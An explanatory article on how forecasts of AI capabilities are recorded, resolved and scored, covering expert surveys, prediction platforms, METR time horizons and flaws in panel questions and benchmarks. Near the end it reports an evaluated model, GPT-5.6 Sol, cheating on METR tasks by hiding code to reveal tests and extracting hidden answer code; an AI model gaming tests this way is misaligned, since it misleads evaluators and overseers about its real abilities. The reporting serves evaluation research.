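# Institutions that verify and publish AI capability forecasts

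## What it means to check a forecast about AI

A capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, with or without a probability. Officials use such forecasts to set policy, investors to allocate capital, and AI companies to plan research. The best-known ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that match or beat people at most kinds of work. Checking a forecast means examining how its author arrived at it and, later, whether it came true. Weather agencies and macroeconomic modelling groups have had decades to make this routine. For AI, a few forecasting platforms, research groups and bloggers do some of the checking, and the rest is not done.

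In March 2025, the AI developer Anthropic wrote in a submission on the US government's AI Action Plan that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Unlike many such statements, this one gives a date and says "will", but it is still hard to check because people can disagree about what counts as powerful. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a more precise definition, so that events can prove the prediction true or false. It also describes the progress through 2027 that the prediction would require, and gives the prediction around a 6% chance of coming true.

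A reviewer can check Anthropic's March 2025 forecast in two ways. The first is method review, which means examining the data, assumptions and inference to judge whether the reasoning was sound given what anyone could know at the time. This can start at once. The second is to build a track record by comparing Anthropic's forecasts with outcomes, preferably many of them, with the misses included. The two checks can give different results, because a forecast can be wrong despite careful reasoning or right by luck. If powerful AI does arrive by early 2027, that alone will not show that Redwood's 6% estimate was a blunder. When a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often things happen, about one in seventeen of the events rated at 6% still occurs. Judging whether Redwood is well calibrated would take a long list of such forecasts.

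### The kinds of forecast in circulation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main forecasting methods and was written for RAND, a US research organisation. The methods differ considerably in what information a checker can obtain and how soon.

Expert surveys ask researchers for dates or probabilities. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The outcome may be decades away, but a reviewer can already examine who answered and how the questions were worded. Wording greatly affects the answers. When the survey asked instead about the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. Surveys can also include questions with nearer dates, such as whether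 AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, which could be settled any day until then. On a 2025 expert panel, a quarter of the members put the chance of this at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

Crowd forecasts come from platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, which combine the predictions of many users. Each question has resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for how the platform will decide the outcome, so questions that close within months quickly produce a track record. The Metaculus median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But Sarma and colleagues point out that verifiable criteria have to be narrower than most people's idea of AGI, which probably makes the predicted dates earlier.

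Trend extrapolations continue a measured curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. If it stands at H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Going from five hours to a forty-hour working week takes three doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would take 21 months, until the second half of 2027. With a doubling every four months, it would take twelve, until late 2026. A year of new measurements can show which forecast is more accurate, provided METR still has long enough tasks. Feedback can also come sooner.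 One forecaster published predictions for 2026 in January of that year and, with ten months left, called the ones on software engineering "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. By then the forecaster worked at METR, the organization making the measurements.

Trends can also break. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. It notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Scoring may partly explain why they look sudden. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many jumps smooth out when researchers score the probability a model gives to the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. A checker needs to know the metric before judging whether a trend held.

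Compute-based models estimate how much computation human-level AI would need and project when that much will be available. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, written in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, based its estimate on the brain's computing capacity and gave a median date of about 2050. Reviewers can test such a model as soon as it is published by changing a parameter and seeing how the forecast shifts. Estimates of the brain's capacity span orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the biological assumptions move the forecast by decades. Each year, reviewers can also compare the model's inputs with what has actually happened. Analysts who put newer trend data into these models got central estimates around 2030.

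Some forecasts are narrative scenarios, which tell a dated story. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, runs from the systems of that year to AI that automates AI research. Such a story is unlikely to come true in full. If it has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the probability that all of them happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. It makes more sense to grade each event as its date passes, which AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has begun to do for itself. Forecasts also change, so someone has to keep every dated version to make clear which one is being graded. Kokotajlo's estimate had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. In November 2026, the group published an update that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under a title ending "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (an intelligence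 explosion is a runaway loop in which AI speeds up AI research).

A company's dated goal can be checked on the date the company named, if it also said what would count as meeting the goal. Wording can make a forecast hard to prove wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and he would not be wrong if it didn't arrive that year. A company also controls part of the outcome and holds much of the evidence.

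### Five functions

Whatever the kind of forecast, a checking institution has five functions to perform. For AI they are spread over many hands.

- Recording means fixing the wording, date, probability and resolution criteria before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus and Manifold do this for the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute does it for experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.
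- Resolving means deciding afterwards what happened. Platforms rule on their own questions; METR, the research group Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute are among those who measure what AI systems can do.
- Scoring turns probabilities and outcomes into a number by a fixed formula, so that forecasters can be compared. Metaculus publishes its own track record, and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups of forecasters between 2021 and 2023.
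- Reviewing methods means going through data, code and assumptions while the outcome is still open. Individual critics do some of this, as Jennifer Lin and Eliezer Yudkowsky did for Biological Anchors, and journals do it for the minority of forecasts that reach them.
- Publishing results means releasing the misses with the hits, and correcting the checks themselves when they turn out to be wrong. Forecast authors often do this for their own work, on their own blogs.

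### Ninety-five old predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) lacked most of these services when they wrote *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were in different formats, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the midpoint if the predictor had given a range, the year assigned a 50% probability if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the source reported a group. If someone had given a date only for a partial or a superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

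The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were quite common. Of the 62 predictions in the "expert" group, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. The data did not support the "Maes-Garreau law", by which forecasters expect AI at the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of that point. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing they could detect. They had reason to expect this, because experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI thirty years ahead gets no feedback.

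The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012. This excluded the predictions with the most distant dates from the failed group.

The comparison of experts with non-experts had a more obvious fault, which Grace (2016) identified in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The public dataset had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each predictor reached a date, and exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", one of eight possible entries. That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, while experts who argued from a model were grouped with the non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the classification was a mistake.

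Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. The share that gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse" but still saw a preference for that range in every group except the last. The regrouped data still roughly supported the finding that predictions cluster, but not the claim about expertise. Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

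A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), closely examined five well-known cases instead of counting predictions. The cases included the original Dartmouth conference on AI and Kurzweil's *Age of Spiritual Machines*.

### Why AI is hard to check

The 2012 analysis could show when people expected AI but, apart from the fifteen failed forecasts, not whether they were right. This was still a problem in early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues treated AGI as a one-time event that had not occurred, which left nobody with a track record of forecasting it.

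People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or related terms. The definition in OpenAI's charter concerns performance at most economically valuable work, whereas "transformative AI" requires a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. A system might meet the first definition years before it changed the economy enough to meet the second. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a numerical definition based on ten domains of human cognition, by which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. This would make forecasts easier to check if other forecasters adopted it. Forecasts may also refer to different stages, because a capability can exist inside a company well before it reaches customers, and reach customers well before it shows in economic statistics. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by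 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Outsiders may also learn of a capability some time after it first existed, so even a well-worded question can resolve late.

When a forecast event has not happened yet, one option is to test forecasters on shorter-range questions and trust those who do well, but it is unclear how far this works. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. Sarma and colleagues take this as a hint that skill on short-range questions may not extend to long-range ones. The evidence is indirect, because lasting disagreement does not show which side is wrong. Steinhardt's comparison bears more directly on accuracy, and it shows that general forecasting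 skill did not guarantee skill even on short-range questions about AI. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margins, and they were still underestimating it in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved.

People also act on forecasts, and so change what happens. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, firms planned around it, and Gordon Moore himself later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic AI forecasts can also help make themselves come true by attracting money and talent. The firms that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, so their spending cannot count as independent confirmation of the dates they predict. Sarma and colleagues add that in thinly traded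 prediction markets, a rich enough participant could move the price to influence the public narrative.

A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a forecaster warns that AI systems will be able to do something dangerous by 2028, a government responds with restrictions, and the capability fails to appear. Under a simple scoring rule, the warning counts as a miss, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the restrictions. Conditional forecasts ("if investment keeps growing at the present rate, then...") help with this because the checker can set a question aside when its condition fails. But each question set aside leaves one fewer outcome to score, and AI forecasting has few to begin with.

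### RAND's diagnosis

The shortage of resolved forecasts is one of three gaps that Sarma and colleagues find in the field. Another is the lack of durable benchmarks, the standard tests used to track AI progress. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it scored about 43% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and later models scored so close together in the high 80s that the test was barely useful for comparing them.

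The third is independent validation of influential models. A single team or even one person typically builds such a model. Biological Anchors drew thoughtful criticism, but outside researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce its results, look for coding errors or test alternative assumptions. Sarma and colleagues want influential models to receive ongoing adversarial review, as climate models do.

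The report also rates the available signals for robustness, meaning consistency and independence, not accuracy. It gives high ratings to growth in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates, and low ratings to specific dates. The high rating for the shift looks a little generous, because agreement between surveys, markets and models is strong evidence only if they are independent of one another. The report warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

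The report also makes the unusual disclosure that three language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while the human researchers directed, fact-checked and revised. The researchers say they caught wrong dates, misattributed quotations and papers that did not exist, and that each coauthor reviewed every reference. Such checks can miss later corrections to real sources. For example, the chapter on validation accurately quotes the 2012 finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" but omits Grace's correction. Armstrong and Sotala had accepted by 2016 that the comparison behind the finding relied on a misread column.

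## Recording a forecast so that it can be settled

Much of Armstrong's work on the 95 predictions went into deciding what the forecasters had meant. A forecaster can spare later readers that work by writing down six things in advance: the event, the threshold it has to pass, the date, the source of the data, the person who will decide the outcome, and what happens if the source disappears.

### From a claim to a question

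The general idea of the claim "AI will do a month of software work by 2027" is clear, but nobody could resolve it objectively. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call a question at this stage a proto-question. They used language models to write 14,073 proto-questions on many topics and add resolution criteria to each. After they filtered out the weak, ambiguous and duplicate questions, 1,499 were left, about one in nine.

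The record should first define the event being forecast. A claim that an AI system will "do a month of software work" presumably means that it will finish one project that would take a professional a month, but fixing 160 unrelated bugs that take an hour each could also count. The bugs are probably much easier, because the system never has to keep a plan going for more than an hour. *Best practices for question writing* lists such "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its author cared about.

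The threshold needs a length and a success rate. Four forty-hour weeks make 160 hours. METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and this choice alone can change the answer:

- At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025 has to double five times to reach 160. At one doubling every four months that takes 20 months, so AI gets there around July 2027.
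- At 80% success, the horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR added that result on 8 May 2026. Getting to 160 hours takes log₂(160/3.1), or about 5.7 doublings. At the same pace that is 23 months, so AI gets there in spring 2028.

If the deadline is the end of 2027, the claim resolves Yes under the first reading and No under the second. So two people could agree about the trend and every model, and still disagree about whether the claim came true.

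The date is ambiguous too. "By 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, so a result in July 2027 would count under only one reading. The forecaster also has to say whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to the publication of its score, since a model released in December might not have a score until the following spring.

Naming METR as the source is not quite enough, because published figures change. In its review of a 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI first gave the year's final score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its panel (LEAP), respondents who forecast the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI saw a baseline of 2%, from an early draft of a study. The study's latest draft gave a range with a midpoint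 of 4.1%. A respondent who expected the share to double would have answered 4% with the first baseline and about 8% with the second.

Someone other than the forecaster should decide the outcome. *Long list of AI questions* has a "resolution council" decide a question about the share of US patents generated mainly by AI. The work-hours question, as quoted in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, resolves by a future edition of the original study or, as a fallback, by "a similar study selected by an FRI-appointed expert panel".

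With all six parts filled in, the claim might become:

> Will METR publish, by 31 March 2028, an estimated time horizon of at least 160 hours at 80% success on software tasks, for an AI model released to the public by 31 December 2027? Only the first estimate published for each model counts. An administrator with no stake in the answer resolves the question. If METR has stopped publishing time horizons, or its tasks are too short to show whether a model reaches 160 hours, three engineers named today decide by majority from other published tests. If those tests do not settle the matter, the administrator annuls the question.

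This is narrower than the original claim. A model could pass METR's tests and still do badly on a month-long project with colleagues, old code and a client who changes the specification. The question's title therefore has to be modest, and Metaculus tells editors in its *Question Checklist* to make sure that a headline claims neither more nor less than the criteria. A short statement and its detailed version can easily differ. In its 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in the main text as a system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote instead requires the system to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

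### Fixing the forecast in time

Readers also need to know when the forecaster answered. The 2026 survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The baseline at the start was 1.5 hours, and METR published the Mythos result on 8 May. Someone who answered 3.4 hours on 21 April was predicting that the horizon would more than double, while someone who gave the same answer on 10 May was predicting a rise of only about 10% over the Mythos result.

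A public timestamp is the simplest record. Forecasting platforms store the time of each forecast, which readers can rely on if they trust the platform. The date on a blog post is weaker evidence, because the author can change the text without changing the date. Bouchard (2025) addressed this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* by giving each of seven additions its own date and time. Readers can then see which objections came before the institute changed its report, provided they trust the author to have dated the additions accurately.

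An archived copy removes some of that dependence. If an independent service such as the Internet Archive saves a page, the copy is good evidence that the page contained that text when it was saved. It does not show when the text first appeared or how it changed between captures.

Preregistration covers the method as well as the forecast. A researcher deposits the prediction and the plan for analysing the results with a registry, such as the Open Science Framework, which dates and locks them. This shows that the plan existed on that date. Readers still have to check whether the researcher followed it, and they cannot tell whether the researcher registered other plans elsewhere. (Some journals go further and review the plan before the results exist.)

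Some forecasts have to stay private, for example because they describe a dangerous capability. The forecaster can still date them with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256 is a common choice. The forecaster joins a long random string r to the forecast m and publishes only

h = SHA-256(r ‖ m).

Later the forecaster releases r and m, and anyone can recompute h. If the forecaster has changed even one character, the result will not match, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The random string r stops readers from guessing m before its release. Without it, if m were just a whole-number percentage, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

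A published hash shows that a text existed by the time the hash appeared, so this evidence is only as reliable as the record of the publication date. It does not show how many other hashes the forecaster posted. Someone could post a hash for each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, later reveal only the correct set, and seem to have predicted all ten answers.

Forecasters can also publish selectively without using cryptography. A forecaster who makes twenty coin-flip predictions in different places, and later links only to the ten or so that came true, appears to have a perfect record. None of the four methods prevents this by itself. To prevent it, the forecaster has to commit to the full list in advance, for instance by numbering the forecasts in one public place and agreeing that any still unopened on a set date will count as misses. Platforms help by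 keeping a user's bad forecasts in the record, although users still choose which questions to answer.

Researchers can also have good reasons to change a recorded forecast. The LEAP researchers, for example, raise any forecast below 19% for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, because AI had already scored 19% and the best score to date cannot fall. Corrections and exclusions for such reasons affect less than 1% of forecasts. The original answers are still worth keeping, because a respondent who wrote 10% had probably misread the question.

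### How platforms and markets decide

Metaculus accepts questions about facts, not opinions. Its guidance gives "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question and suggests asking for the country's score in the 2050 *Freedom in the World* report instead. Metaculus' *Question Writing* says only administrators can resolve questions, so authors cannot resolve their own. Administrators reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort.

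That limit is workable for ordinary questions. An expert hired by Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each of 100 questions. But the limit favours questions that somebody else will answer with a published number, which for AI is often a benchmark score. A question like "did this system do a month of an engineer's work?" might take days to investigate.

Metaculus uses two labels for questions without a usable answer. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened. "Annulled" means that the facts are clear enough but the question's wording does not cover them, or that the question rests on an assumption that turned out to be false. Neither kind counts towards forecasters' scores.

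Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. In their own sample of 100 machine-written questions, an expert annulled three. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the figure needed. They estimate a rate of 3.9% from this sample and present it as better than Metaculus's, but the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same.

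Their automated resolver also annulled too few questions. It annulled five of the full 1,499, whereas a rate of 3.9% would mean about 58. The agents running on Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. This could distort the scores, since forecasters gain or lose points on questions that had no valid answer.

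Prediction markets face the same problems with their customers' money at stake. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, writes the rules of its contracts and determines the outcomes itself. Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, uses an outside system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and others can challenge it by posting their own. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote, and they may have bets on the market they are judging. On Manifold, where people mostly play for points, the creator of a market normally resolves it.

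*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a dispute over a Kalshi market about debt. The headline and the detailed rules did not match, many traders lost real money, and the page later changed to highlight the problem. One participant saw a case for some leniency, saying that Metaculus sometimes resolves a question on a technicality, against what most people consider the obvious answer, and that many people would not bother to write questions if Manifold demanded the same precision.

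Ambiguous wording can go unnoticed for years. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant "regularly sells" an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. Naming one in 2016 would have been safer, because neither side knew then which interpretation would help it.

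### OpenAI's missing category

One question in the 2025 survey, which the website AI Digest ran, could not be settled despite its careful wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several risk areas. The question asked whether the rating for persuasion, one of those areas, would rise from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the organisers resolved the question as "N/A", as Epoch AI reports.

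The question had a clear threshold, a deadline and a public source. But OpenAI wrote the scale, applied it to its own models and could drop it at any time. The organisers could have copied the framework's 2023 definition of "high" into the question and appointed reviewers to apply it if OpenAI stopped doing so. The reviewers would still have depended partly on what OpenAI chose to release.

Annulling a question is fair to the individual forecaster, but it could bias the record. If companies tend to drop or redefine a risk category just as their models approach the next level, the annulled questions would be the ones on which forecasts of rapid progress were about to come true. One removed category is not evidence of such a pattern. A track record should list annulled questions with the reason for each, so that readers can see a pattern if there is one.

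Even when a question does resolve, forecasts can reflect how candid respondents expect the company to be, as well as how they expect its technology to develop. According to Epoch AI, some respondents may have underestimated rises in the other risk areas because they expected OpenAI to underreport them.

### Asking a panel instead

Some questions never had a data source, such as whether AI progress will have been "rapid" by 2030. Intersubjective resolution settles these questions by asking a panel of people later and using their answer.

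LEAP included a question of this kind in its first wave. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days and weeks. Respondents predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

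The November 2025 report presented this as a probability: "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world will most closely match the rapid scenario. Bouchard objected that a share of people is different from a probability. For example, if an election model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 80%. The blogger titotal worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and raised the issue with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed the sentence to "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario is the closest match.

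The gap between the two quantities can be large. Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of the panel that the forecaster expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share expected to choose "rapid" if it is not. The institute scores the answer by its squared error, so the best answer is the expected share:

s = a·p + b·(1 − p).

In one of titotal's examples, the forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of wrongly declaring it if it doesn't. If 90% and 20% are treated as the shares of the panel expected to declare rapid progress in each case, the forecaster's best answer is 36%. The formula can also be used to infer a forecaster's probability from their answer. A forecaster with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only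 about a 4% chance. One who expected 50% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and 5% to declare it wrongly would also answer 23%, but would believe the chance was 40%. The share and the probability are certain to match only if the panel is unanimous and always right.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation halfway through a survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread the question. In a footnote, the institute had described the question in yet another way, as asking for the probability that panelists would choose a scenario. titotal concluded that nobody can now tell which question the respondents thought they were answering, so the new wording corrects the report but not the data. The institute had already excluded another confusing question, about AI in school classrooms, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

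Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the problem had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers were most likely to quote this question.

The institute asked forecasters to predict a count of votes so that it could score their answers and reward accuracy. If it had asked for the probability of rapid progress, people might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had happened, and nobody could score the answers. Karger added that the format separates a forecaster's own bias from the judgement of the group. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still accurately predict what everyone else will say. The institute also cites earlier research in which experts' combined forecasts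 proved accurate.

The objection is that the method measures opinion. That may not matter much when the facts are plain. Bouchard gives the example of a volcano. Nearly all volcanologists will agree on whether it has erupted, so asking them is an odd but reliable way to find out. Experts agree much less about AI. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while Bouchard considered that scenario close to AGI. If people differ this much about existing systems, the vote in 2030 will partly reflect how each panelist reads the scenarios. The panelists are also voting on their own forecasts, which gives them a small incentive to decide that their predictions came true.

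The institute worded its 2026 question on AGI more carefully. It asked for the probability that more than 50% of panelists will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The answer is a probability, although the event still depends on the panelists' opinion. titotal suggests asking forecasters first for their own probability of each scenario and then, separately, for a prediction about the panel. The institute could score only the second answer.

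All these questions can be settled only if the panel still exists when they come due. The institute has planned monthly surveys through 2028, two years before the vote on the three scenarios. Unless it extends the project or names a successor, the question about the scenarios could lose its source, as the one on persuasion did.

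## Benchmarks as the measure of what happened

Most AI forecast questions don't need a panel because they name a benchmark, and the score that someone publishes after running the test settles the question. But the same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester sets up the test. According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a score depends not only on the model but also on the benchmark, its version, the harness (the software and rules around the model), the computing budget, the judge and the date. If a question names only the benchmark, the tester chooses the rest after the forecasters have answered.

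### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the group's current figures and explains how METR produces them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. METR estimates the length of the others.

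METR then tries the model on a small development set and picks a harness that suits it, so different models may run in different harnesses. The model attempts each task in the main set six times, within limits on time and tokens (the units of text it reads and writes). Scoring is mostly automatic. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff review to find attempts in which the model cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score those.

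From the passes and failures METR fits a curve. In a March post on its statistical model, METR (2026) gives a formula that makes the probability of completing a task of length t

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

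A time horizon is a point on a fitted curve, and a model with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve also depends heavily on which tasks METR happens to have. In March 2026 the set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the 95% intervals often extended a factor of two in each direction. One of the method's main authors thinks many people overstate its precision, according to a note on its limits that METR (2026) published in January.

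### Who runs the tests

METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations. It can test released models much as any customer could, but its access to unreleased models depends on what the developer allows. OpenAI gave it two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's unedited reasoning, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. METR (2026) wrote in the post that this review was informally understood to cover only confidential information and had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that used non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

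Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5 were similar. According to METR's summary (2026), the agreement was unpaid, METR had access over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on the final text. METR also worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

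Epoch AI is a nonprofit funded by grants and commissioned work, some of it for AI companies. It mostly tests models after their release. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that raises donations, runs the ARC-AGI tests, in which systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. It keeps the test puzzles private, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test a model that runs there. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government, which funds it. Companies let it test unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

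These organisations are separate but share some tools. The AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, the evaluation software that METR adopted in January 2026, so a fault in Inspect could affect both organisations' results.

A forecasting question that relies on one of these groups as its source also depends on what the group chooses to publish. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers sound. In mid-August 2026 its tracker had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. If the most capable models are also the hardest to measure, questions about the longest horizon will resolve No too often.

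### Three time horizons for one model

Suppose someone predicted in early 2026 that METR would measure a 50% time horizon above 32 hours for an OpenAI model by the end of June. On 26 June METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

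| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Above 32 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Yes |

The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The rule on cheating therefore matters far more here than most disagreements about the trend.

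Counting the attempts as failures makes sense if the forecast is about work that a client would accept, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model for getting around the task, which may take skill, but not the skill the task was meant to test. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

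METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours, which would most naturally resolve the question as No, but the interval around that figure includes 32 hours, and METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. An administrator would have to decide whether such an estimate counts as a measurement. Counting only the first published estimate would not help, because METR published all three in one post. The question would have needed a rule on cheating and a fallback for estimates that METR does not consider robust.

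METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because the conclusion relies on the trend, it cannot also be evidence that the trend held, though the approach may be a sensible way to assess risk.

### Corrections and faulty answer keys

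A published score can also change after a question has resolved. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a penalty on β that made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so most of their data lie on the upper part of the curve, and a flatter curve drawn through those data reaches 50% at a longer task length. On 3 March METR in effect removed the penalty, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A question with a threshold of 13 hours could therefore have resolved Yes on a figure of 15 hours that METR later cut to 12.

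Nobody disputes that the penalty was a mistake, but other choices have no clearly right answer and can change the figures more. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by only 5–10%.

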